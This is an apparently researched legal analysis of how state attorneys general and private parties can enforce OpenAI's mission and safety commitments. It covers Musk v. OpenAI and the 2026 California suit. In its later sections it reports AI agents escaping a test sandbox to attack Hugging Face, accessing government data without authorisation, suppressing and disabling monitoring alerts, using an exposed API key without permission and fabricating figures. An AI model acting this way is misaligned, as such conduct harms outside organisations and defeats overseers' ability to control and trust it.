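### The attorneys general and the choice of law

An attorney general can sue a charity without owning shares, but cannot use that power to sue the PBC's directors for failing to balance competing interests, because Section 367 bars that claim by anyone without the required stake. An attorney general could sue the Foundation's directors for breach of their own duty. Because the Foundation holds more than 2% of the PBC, the attorney general could also ask the court to make the Foundation bring the shareholder's claim against the PBC's directors.

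Bonta's office based its authority on the nonprofit's founding documents well before the MOU. On 6 December 2024, Deputy Attorney General Christopher Lamerdin wrote to OpenAI that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked about asset transfers, the restructuring plan and the assets' value (The Markup, 2025).

The coalition's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that the internal affairs doctrine, which favours Delaware law, did not prevent California from acting. OpenAI noted the dispute in its reply of 15 May 2025 but left it open while it was cooperating with both attorney general offices.

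The argument for applying Delaware law is that directors need one set of duties, because a board might receive contradictory orders if every state where a charity operated could define them. The argument for applying California law is that the internal affairs doctrine governs relations inside a corporation, whereas a state that protects charitable assets is acting for the public. It also rests on the fact that OpenAI's assets and staff are largely in California.

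The dispute mattered little in 2025, because the two attorneys general negotiated nearly the same conditions. It would matter a lot if one of them wanted to remove a Foundation director and the other didn't. Jennings can apply her own state's law in her own state's courts, so the dispute is a problem only for Bonta's office. Now that California has sued, OpenAI has more reason to pursue the dispute, although the nonprofit accepted in the MOU that California's charity statute applies to it.

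### Directors, employees and the public

The choice of law could also decide whether a dissenting director of the Foundation can sue. Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code lists who can sue when a nonprofit formed in the state breaches a charitable trust. The list includes the nonprofit's officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorises.

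Suppose Paul Christiano concluded that the Foundation was ignoring its mission and the other directors outvoted him. Under California's list, a director in his position could sue. Delaware law is more restrictive. In *Schoon v. Smith* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to let a director who owned no shares in an ordinary company sue on its behalf, partly because shareholders could already do so. The Foundation has no shareholders, so a Delaware court might make an exception for its directors, but Christiano could not count on that. He would do better to take his evidence to an attorney general.

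Working for the company does not give employees the right to enforce its mission. They can sue as shareholders if they meet the ownership threshold, and they can offer a court their views in someone else's case. In April 2025, a group of former OpenAI employees filed a proposed brief supporting Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The brief described the nonprofit's control as a "fundamental safeguard". OpenAI's lawyers then quoted the brief to California Attorney General Rob Bonta as evidence that the existing structure had served the mission well.

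Members of the public are in an even weaker position to sue. Courts sometimes let a charity's beneficiaries sue when they form a small, identifiable group with a special interest, such as the residents of a charitable nursing home. That exception is very unlikely to apply to a charity whose beneficiaries are all of humanity.

### Permission to sue for the state

In California, private people who have no claim of their own can apply to the attorney general for relator status, which allows them to bring a case in the state's name. A relator normally runs and pays for the lawsuit while the attorney general supervises it. This lets the state pursue cases that it lacks the staff for, and the attorney general can refuse applicants who seem to have private motives.

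Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied to California to sue as relators. The state served its refusal on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) reports that Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general, wrote that the action would not serve Californians' overall public interest. She also wrote that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets "for his own use", whereas a relator generally has no personal stake in the outcome. Two months earlier, Musk had bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit, an offer that OpenAI called a sham.

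Musk's lawyers told the federal court that the California attorney general's refusal to join his suit against OpenAI was only preliminary and that they might challenge it (Harrison, 2025, *Musk may challenge California on any decision not to join suit*). In June the attorney general's office declined to reconsider. *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (MLex, 2025) quotes Noble as writing that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was replying as a courtesy.

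Much of this reasoning was about Musk himself, so it does not rule out a relator with no commercial interest in OpenAI. A coalition of nonprofits would be a more natural candidate. But the procedure requires the attorney general's consent, so it is of little use to anyone who thinks the attorney general has been too lenient.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk had also sued on his own behalf in 2024, in the federal court for northern California. He sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Microsoft became a defendant too. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million through an intermediary, left its board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023.

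A donor normally loses control of a gift once a charity has accepted it, and the attorney general is left to make sure that the charity uses it properly. Musk argued that his gifts had created a charitable trust, a binding obligation to use the money for the purpose he had attached to it. He used this argument to support both his claim that OpenAI had done wrong and his right to sue over it.

In December 2024 Elon Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from restructuring while his case went on. She refused in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her finding that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. She also saw evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

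Yet she said that if the gifts had created a trust, the balance of fairness "would certainly tip toward plaintiffs". Fortune (2025) reported that she seemed inclined in that case to block the nonprofit's loss of control. Without a trust, Musk would have had no standing. Because of the public interest at stake, she offered him a trial on the claim that autumn, although she did not expect the whole case to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

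Musk had also tried to bring California into the case by naming its attorney general, Bonta, in an amended complaint. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, according to MLex's *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit* (2025). He relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from private suits in federal court. A private plaintiff therefore cannot easily force an attorney general to take sides.

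On 17 October 2025, eleven days before the restructuring closed, OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The judge refused in January 2026. The order, published by FindLaw, covers Musk's claims for breach of charitable trust, two kinds of fraud, and unjust enrichment (the allegation that the defendants profited unfairly at his expense). Microsoft won only part of its own motion.

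OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue because he had given the money through an intermediary, but the judge rejected this. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that she found the evidence unclear but noted Musk's claim that he gave on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Because a jury could believe him, he was entitled to a trial.

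This is the most encouraging ruling so far for private enforcement of an AI developer's mission, but few other people could use it, because a plaintiff must have given money and must show that the gift came with terms. Anthropic began as a company with investors, so no donor could bring the same claim against it. The judge sent the case to trial more than two months after the attorneys general decided not to oppose the restructuring, which shows that their decision did not end private claims.

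At trial, Musk sought Altman's removal, the reversal of the 2025 restructuring and a sum that Free Press Journal put at $150 billion and The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) put at up to $134 billion. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations had come without conditions and that he had once proposed a for-profit structure himself, provided that he controlled it.

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously rejected Musk's claims after less than two hours of deliberation. The jurors decided only that he had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives cut-off dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk occurred before those dates. He had testified that he understood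 the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. OpenAI, which had publicly announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, replied that someone so close to its early years should have known much sooner.

The verdict was advisory, so the decision was formally the judge's. She adopted it at once, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" to support it. Nobody ruled on whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached one. Free Press Journal nevertheless quoted Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, as saying that the verdict had mostly relieved concern over whether OpenAI had broken its charitable mission. The verdict did reduce the risk from Musk, but it does not follow that it reduced the risk from the attorneys general.

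Attorneys general have much longer to act than Musk, whose case failed because he missed the deadline. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so a claim about OpenAI's 2019 transfer of assets to its for-profit subsidiary could in principle remain open until 2029. Bonta would have to explain why his promise not to object to the 2025 restructuring did not cover this claim, and OpenAI would point out that it received an independent valuation of the assets at the time.

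Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Because the finding on timing was largely a matter of fact, an appeals court would normally overturn it only if it was clearly wrong. Even if he won, the case would probably go back for a decision on the questions the jury never reached. In July 2026, International Business Times still described the appeal as one Musk had vowed to file. The appeal it reported as under way was xAI's, in a separate case accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

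## What the attorneys general did after the 2026 incidents

Two months after the jury rejected Musk's claims, the attorneys general had a new reason to use their powers over OpenAI. In July 2026, hundreds of the company's experimental AI agents escaped a test environment, reached the internet and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

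### The letter from 15 states and Alabama's subpoena

In early August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 state attorneys general in writing to Sam Altman. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes their instruction to keep everything "relating in any way to" the intrusion, including records of any other accounts or services the agents had used. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office wrote in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that the coalition believed the model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight.

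A letter like this cannot compel an answer, but it has legal weight. A company must keep relevant evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, and after August OpenAI could hardly claim it hadn't foreseen one. If it then deleted the agents' logs, a judge could penalise it or let a jury infer that the logs were damaging.

Alabama had signed the letter, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, which OpenAI could not simply ignore. The subpoena cites section 8-19-9 of the state's code, part of its law against deceptive trade practices, and defines "OpenAI" to include the OpenAI Foundation and the board members of every company in the group (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama has no supervisory role over the Foundation and no agreement with it, but consumer law gave its attorney general a way to demand the Foundation's records.

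One of the 16 requests is for the name of every employee who has ever raised a safety concern about any model test, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Those employees would be useful witnesses, but many of them probably raised their concerns inside the company without expecting a state official to learn their names. The law may also treat them differently from employees who choose to contact the state.

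### Subpoenas from California and Delaware

Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September. At a conference that month, he said his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. He served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and announced it the next day, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*.

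In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office said that developers had "a moral and legal responsibility" to ensure their models did not carry out cyberattacks. Bonta said this responsibility covered testing and development as well as models already in use. This was important because consumer law usually concerns products that people can buy, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models.

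The announcement refers to California's laws in general and does not mention the MOU, which already entitled Bonta to "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. But if OpenAI withheld something, he would have to sue for breach and persuade a judge that the phrase covered it. A subpoena lists the documents it demands, and California law lets the head of a state department ask a court to order the recipient to produce them.

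Delaware's subpoena became public on 2 November, when Baker linked it to the Hugging Face attack. A year earlier, the Delaware Department of Justice had announced that its review of the restructuring secured "structural reform and action on safety", so Jennings had reason to ask whether the promised action had been taken. It is unclear which legal power she used. Delaware's attorney general can investigate consumer fraud, as Alabama's can, and has a general power to subpoena evidence on matters of public safety. Neither power depends on OpenAI's history as a charity.

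Her authority over charities would let her ask different questions, such as what the SSC knew about the agents' behaviour before July, whether the Foundation's directors asked for more information, and whether they considered using the committee's powers. Only a subpoena issued under that authority would test whether the Foundation is doing what Jennings approved. A consumer-fraud subpoena might turn up the same documents, but she would be searching them for false statements to customers.

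### The nonprofits' suit against five developers

On 12 November, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX in the San Francisco Superior Court. Public Citizen's co-president had wanted the attorneys general to dissolve OpenAI's nonprofit. The groups' lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, whose firm published the complaint (Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*).

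The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Private plaintiffs can sue under it only if they lost money or property because of the practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test if it had to spend its own resources responding to a company's conduct. The developers will probably dispute whether the groups suing them did.

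The complaint draws heavily on the developers' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the risk that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's amended filing for its stock-market listing, dated 10 November, where the company told investors that a catastrophic AI incident might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Besides the Hugging Face incident, they list others, two of which press reports attributed to Anthropic's models: a false tip to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled Georgia vote data.

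The groups argue that developers who admit they cannot reliably control their systems have no realistic plan to prevent harm, and write that the defendants "must be stopped". The incidents are stronger evidence than the quoted warnings. A judge could accept every warning and still hesitate to stop the defendants, because a statement that a technology is dangerous does not show that a particular business practice is unlawful or unfair.

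Google and Meta have no public mission in their charters, but the plaintiffs are suing them on the same terms as Anthropic and OpenAI. If the suit succeeds, a law that applies to any business in California will restrain the developers.

### What California pleaded

Bonta sued on 16 November, also in the San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for people or companies that the state may name later. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), and makes two claims, one under the UCL and one for public nuisance under section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets authorised officials end conditions that harm the public.

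The California Department of Justice did not plead a breach of the MOU or a violation of charity law. The complaint's caption and nine introductory paragraphs do not mention the MOU, the mission or the SSC. There, the state calls OpenAI "a leading artificial intelligence business" and argues that it must develop models safely "like any business". In October 2025, Bonta had promised to monitor OpenAI's "ongoing adherence to its charitable mission", CalMatters reported. Any reference to the mission later in the complaint would be background, because the court will rule only on the claims the state pleaded.

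Naming the Foundation as a defendant may still bring its role into the case. The introduction calls both organisations "OpenAI", but the state will eventually have to explain what each did. California courts do not hold a company liable under the UCL merely because it has a stake in another that broke the law. They look for personal participation in the practice and control over it.

If the Foundation argues that it had no control over how the PBC tested its models, it will support critics who call its control illusory, and Bonta could use that argument in a later case under the MOU or charity law. If it says that the SSC oversaw the tests, it will give the state evidence that it took part in them. It could instead argue that the committee had authority over testing but received no warning, which would turn attention to what the PBC's staff had told the committee.

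### The claim that OpenAI's safety statements were misleading

In its complaint, the state first alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in secure "sandboxes" (environments isolated from outside networks) and kept its experimental sessions under strict control and constant oversight. The state then alleges that the sandbox was flawed, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents for weeks, and that it continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. If both sets of allegations are true, the assurances were misleading.

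The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", though the introduction does not name them. A company does not break the law simply by ignoring its own policy, but if it has told customers that it follows careful procedures, evidence that staff disregarded them helps to prove that the statement was false.

The state does not have to prove that any customer relied on the assurances or lost money, because only private plaintiffs must show a loss. To prove a fraudulent practice under the UCL, the state only has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It also does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone, although it alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous.

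OpenAI's most promising defence is probably the wording and context of its statements. Courts distinguish a specific factual claim, such as a statement that staff monitor every test around the clock, from a general expression of commitment to safety. OpenAI also published warnings alongside its assurances. The state itself alleges that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which OpenAI can cite to show that it did not hide the danger. The state can answer that people who knew about the danger had more reason to rely on OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards.

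Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's later disclosures. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's statement from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These disclosures could show that the problem continued after July, which is important for an injunction, but they don't show that OpenAI's earlier statements were false when it made them.

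Enforcing safety promises this way could encourage companies to say less, because a developer that publishes little about its testing gives an attorney general fewer statements to prove false. The risk is smaller in California than it would be elsewhere, because the state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. The act, which the caption does not cite, also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

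The UCL claim covers OpenAI's conduct as well as its statements. According to IBTimes UK, the state also alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to access other organisations' systems without authorisation, including non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack. The court could find this practice unlawful or unfair even if it decided that nobody had been misled. If the state relies on California's computer-crime law, it will have to show that the access was knowing, and OpenAI says that no one there knew what the agents were doing to Hugging Face.

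### The public nuisance claim

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as a road, a river or the safety of a neighbourhood. It must affect a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that unsafe testing endangers anyone who relies on an internet-connected computer. The state says in its complaint that businesses, governments and the public should not "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from the companies' experiments.

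California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court largely upheld an order that three companies pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing that it was dangerous. The state's allegations about what OpenAI knew matter for the same reason. The state calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to run tests in a flawed environment on models it knew were dangerous.

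OpenAI can reply that lead paint was on the walls of thousands of homes, whereas the agents attacked a limited number of organisations, each of which can sue for its own losses. The state can answer that these incidents show a continuing risk to everyone else. A court can order a defendant to remove a hazard before a disaster happens, but the weaker the evidence of widespread harm so far, the more the claim depends on predictions about future models.

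The court will also have to weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct, and the result may depend on how it defines the conduct. California asks it to consider the value of *unsafe* testing, which is low almost by definition, while OpenAI will want it to consider the value of testing in general. The state criticises the company for removing safeguards from its models during experiments, but an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can break into a network has to test it without the safeguards that make it refuse. The state's better argument is that a developer who removes safeguards must contain the model more securely, and it alleges plenty of facts to support this.

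Another objection is that judges should not regulate an industry through nuisance law. In September Bonta joined a bipartisan group of attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate large AI models. OpenAI could cite this as an admission that the rules he wants do not yet exist. He could reply that legislatures often write detailed rules for conduct that the general law already forbids.

### What a court could order

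The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted only the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI says it lost control of its agents, the two named defendants would together owe about $400,000, which is trivial for a company valued at $852 billion. If it instead counted every person who received a misleading statement, and there were a million of them, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. Judges have considerable discretion over both the count and the amount.

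The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, and to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those profits may be hard to calculate, because a test of an unreleased model earns nothing by itself. The state would have to trace revenue to products that OpenAI developed faster or sold more easily because it skimped on containment.

Penalizing the Foundation is also difficult because its assets are charitable and California's attorney general has a duty to protect them. A penalty would reduce what the Foundation could spend on its mission, and a large judgment against the PBC would lower the value of the Foundation's shares in it. Bonta can reasonably answer that charities must obey the law too, but even a judge who agreed might prefer to put most of the financial burden on the PBC.

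An injunction could change much more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The claim for abatement, which means removing the hazard, could have a similar effect. The SSC can already require safety measures from inside OpenAI, but the company would face punishment for contempt if it disobeyed a judge's order to adopt them. The judge would need expert help to write an order precise enough to enforce, and an order that named a particular technical measure could be out of date within a year.

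### The alleged obstruction and OpenAI's reply

According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), California accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation. The company allegedly answered Bonta's subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside organisations.

The state says OpenAI admitted to more than 80 losses of control, so the company did give Bonta's office that important fact. The dispute seems to be mainly about the details, such as which systems the agents reached and what staff did about it. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without the details, outsiders cannot tell how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face.

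The caption does not list obstruction as a separate claim. Bonta could have asked a court to enforce his subpoenas, and he sued only 47 days after serving the one in September. The lawsuit will give him broader tools, including the power to question witnesses under oath, but OpenAI can ask the court to dismiss the case before it has to hand over much evidence. The Los Angeles Times reports that his office also asked anyone with relevant information to come forward. That request includes OpenAI's employees.

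OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that California seemed to be singling out his company for a problem that all the leading developers had found in their own models (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

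The complaint that California singled out OpenAI has some support. Anthropic's models also accessed systems without permission, and Bonta had said he was examining both companies. But the UCL claim concerns what OpenAI told the public, which may differ from what Anthropic said, and the state does not have to sue every offender at once. OpenAI's publication of the reports is a better defense than this complaint, but it only partly answers the accusation of secrecy, because a company that writes its own account decides what to include, and the state says it asked for more.

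### Steps since the California suit

Oregon sued OpenAI the day after California, over children's use of ChatGPT. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), Oregon seeks at least $2.035 billion, and eight other states had brought suits on 14 October. Florida had sued OpenAI in June and named Sam Altman personally, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

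On 18 November Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, said her office had opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and other AI companies over the "apparent infiltration of banks by rogue AI agents" (Reuters' *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*). She did not name the other companies or the banks. The investigation may not lead to charges, and prosecutors usually have to prove a guilty state of mind, which would be difficult if no employee knew what an agent was doing.

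IBTimes UK reported after California's filing that no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

### Why California did not sue on its own agreement

The suits that states have brought against OpenAI this year have a good deal in common, whether or not the state had an agreement with the company:

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Main subject | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
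| Florida | 1 June | ChatGPT's risks to the public | Deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation, public nuisance |
| California | 16 November | Unsafe testing and misleading safety statements | UCL, public nuisance |
| Oregon | 17 November | ChatGPT and children | Unlawful trade practices, negligence, unjust enrichment, public nuisance |

Bonta may therefore have chosen consumer law and public nuisance because attorneys general ordinarily use them and their procedures are well understood. The UCL also applies directly to the PBC, which did not sign the MOU. The list of lawyers on the complaint is consistent with this explanation. The eight people listed under Bonta's name do not include Christopher Lamerdin, who wrote to OpenAI about its charitable assets in 2024, or Caitlin Noble, who rejected Musk's application to sue for the state.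 The lawyers who did bring the case may have chosen the kind they knew.

He may also have wanted a ruling that would apply to the whole industry. A ruling on the MOU would bind only OpenAI, but a ruling that careless testing of dangerous models is a public nuisance could be used against Anthropic, Google or any other developer with operations in California. His office titled its announcement of the suit *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which suggests a message to more than one company. However, the state's allegations about misleading statements and unanswered subpoenas are specific to OpenAI.

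The choice also avoids several arguments. Under the MOU, OpenAI could dispute whether the commitments were promises, whether the PBC's conduct counted against the nonprofit, and whether the incident had breached any term. Under charity law, it could argue that Delaware law governed the directors' duties. The internal affairs doctrine should not block the UCL and nuisance claims, because they concern how a business treats outsiders. A lawyer might choose these claims because the agreement is weak, but might also choose them when the agreement is strong, because it is sensible to bring the simplest case first.

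Critics of the 2025 deal could argue less charitably that by suing for breach, Bonta would be admitting that a settlement he had defended failed to secure the safety he promised. In a May 2026 letter, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition had asked him to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project. Critics could add that outsiders have been more willing than he has to measure OpenAI against the MOU, as the *OpenAI Report Card* did on the agreement's first anniversary. But no public evidence shows that embarrassment influenced the decision, and an attorney general who wanted to avoid the subject could have sued the PBC without the Foundation.

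Bonta may instead be waiting for evidence. To show that the Foundation neglected its duties, he would need to know what its directors and the SSC learned before July and what they did about it. OpenAI holds the records that would show this, and his office says the company has produced very little in response to its subpoenas. He might get them through the existing case. The MOU also names the San Francisco Superior Court for disputes, so he could try to add a claim under the agreement without changing courts.

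His next steps may help distinguish these explanations. If he obtains the SSC's records and then adds a claim under the MOU or the Supervision Act, that would suggest he was holding the agreement in reserve. If the records show a clear failure by the Foundation and he still relies only on the UCL and nuisance, it will be harder to dismiss the suspicion that his office doubts its own agreement or would rather not test it.

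## What would count as a breach

An attorney general who sued on the conditions would find some breaches much easier to prove than others. He would need only the dates and a list of directors to show that OpenAI had missed a deadline, but to show that directors had considered revenue in a safety decision, he would need their minutes and messages, and a judge willing to infer the directors' reasons from those records.

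The table sorts the main conditions this way and lists their paragraph numbers in the MOU with the California Department of Justice. The last column gives the public record up to mid-November 2026.

| How to show a breach | Condition | Evidence needed | First-year record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date or document | Second nonprofit-only director within a year (14) | Membership of both boards on 28 October 2026 | Met on 9 September |
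| Date or document | Annual public report on the mission (17) | Absence of a report after a year | No report found |
| Date or document | SSC chair outside the PBC's board (10) | List of PBC directors | Met |
| Date or document | Prompt delivery of the SSC contract to the attorney general (9) | Date of the contract and date he received it | Nothing public |
| Date or document | 21 days' notice of certain changes (19) | Date of the nonprofit's consent and date a complete notice arrived | No change known that required notice |
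| Date or document | Regular meetings (18) and annual training for directors (21) | Calendars, letters and attendance records | Nothing public |
| Judgment | Independent majority on the PBC's board (15) | The board's reasons and the directors' business ties | Disputed; criteria unpublished |
| Judgment | Only the mission in safety decisions (8) | Minutes or messages showing that money influenced a decision | No minutes public |
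| Judgment | Mitigating risks to teens and others (12) | Safeguards of October 2025 compared with later ones | Disputed since the Hugging Face attack |
| Judgment | Acting to further the mission (5) | What the Foundation's directors knew, asked and did | Two formal requests to delay a model |

It is easiest to prove a breach of the conditions that protect the public least. OpenAI could appoint the director, publish the report and attend every meeting, and still release a dangerous model. These conditions matter mainly because they produce evidence about whether OpenAI is meeting the other conditions. For example, an attorney general who has the SSC contract knows which decisions needed the committee's approval.

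The public can check only a few of the attorneys general's conditions. Neither attorney general has announced a late notice or a missing contract, but this is weak evidence that OpenAI complied, since they might raise a lapse privately first.

### The first year

OpenAI met the deadline for the second director seven weeks early. In July the OpenAI Foundation had announced two directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards and so increased the overlap. On 9 September it appointed Paul Christiano to its own board and to the SSC. It described him as a non-voting observer on the PBC's board.

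A strict reader could still object that nobody made the move OpenAI described. OpenAI had said on its website that a second director would "transition" to the Foundation's board alone, which matches the MOU's reference to a "current" director, but nine people still sit on both boards. OpenAI can answer that Christiano was a current director when the year ended. A court would probably agree, because the condition's purpose was to add a second director from outside the PBC's board, but no court has interpreted the paragraph.

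The annual report is a more serious gap. Not For Private Gain expected the first one soon after September, because the restructuring had closed in late October 2025, but none was publicly visible by mid-November. OpenAI's best defence is that paragraph 17 requires reports "at least annually" without giving a date, whereas paragraph 14 requires the new director "within one year of the Recapitalization". OpenAI could argue that the first report will cover 2026 and is due after the year ends. A judge might accept a delay of a few months, but not an indefinite one.

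OpenAI might also point to the framework it released in September for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its models, along with accounts of six incidents. In one, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, a model used an exposed API key (a password for software) without permission and then made up the earnings figures it had failed to find. OpenAI promised to publish such reports even before fully fixing a problem. These disclosures are useful, but paragraph 17 requires reports that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", and a list of failures does not do that by itself.

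Another dispute concerns what the mission is. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's latest tax filing omits "safely" from the mission statement, where it had appeared in every earlier filing. The *OpenAI Report Card* treats this as removing safety from the mission. The change probably has no effect under the MOU, because paragraph 3 defines the mission by the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax forms. If OpenAI argued that safety was no longer part of its mission, it would also have to contend with its Charter, which lists long-term safety among its principles, and with the September 2025 letter in which both attorneys general interpreted the mission as requiring safe deployment.

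In November 2025, Not For Private Gain proposed five indicators of whether OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. They go further than the conditions, so OpenAI could fail one without breaching anything. OpenAI has clearly met the indicator that asked for an independent nonprofit director with relevant expertise. That director, Christiano, led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

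The group also wanted the nonprofit to have an independent chief executive who was qualified to oversee the PBC's safety decisions. The Foundation had not appointed one by September. In March it had said it would recruit an executive director, but that person would oversee its grantmaking, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

Its other hires have a similar emphasis. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) lists new heads of life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, a chief financial officer and a director of operations. The head of AI resilience, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, will work partly on model safety, but the announcement did not assign him or anyone else to the SSC. As far as outsiders can tell, the indicator of full-time staff and expert consultants for the committee therefore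 remains unmet.

The remaining indicators concern openness and divided loyalties. OpenAI now discloses more about incidents, but it has not published the financial terms of the Foundation's warrant, the 2024 document defining the SSC's powers, or a plan for keeping its promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI. No public document describes how the nine directors who sit on both boards separate their roles.

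The *Report Card* adds a conflict of interest that came out in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. About two months after the MOU, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Adam D'Angelo hold personal stakes. Inside Philanthropy still listed D'Angelo as a member of the SSC in August 2026, so someone with a financial interest in how much computing power OpenAI buys helps decide whether its models are safe. Paragraph 16 requires "robust" conflict-of-interest policies. The contract would not breach it if directors with no stake had approved the contract after full disclosure, so an attorney general would need to know who voted.

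Little is publicly known about the SSC's decisions. The only formal interventions on record are two delays that its chair, Zico Kolter, described in court without naming the models or giving reasons. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian account of TechCrunch's reporting, writes that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra, the flagship model that OpenAI launched in September. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of them. The committee presumably allowed Astra's release, but whether it imposed any conditions is unknown.

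### The Hugging Face attack

Paragraph 9 of the MOU gives the SSC oversight of safety practices in "model development and deployment". This counts against an argument OpenAI might make, that the SSC exists to approve releases and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on unreleased models. The earlier practice that the paragraph preserves also seems to include testing, and the attack came out of a cybersecurity evaluation. When OpenAI made the committee independent in September 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that it would supervise safety evaluations of new models and could delay launches.

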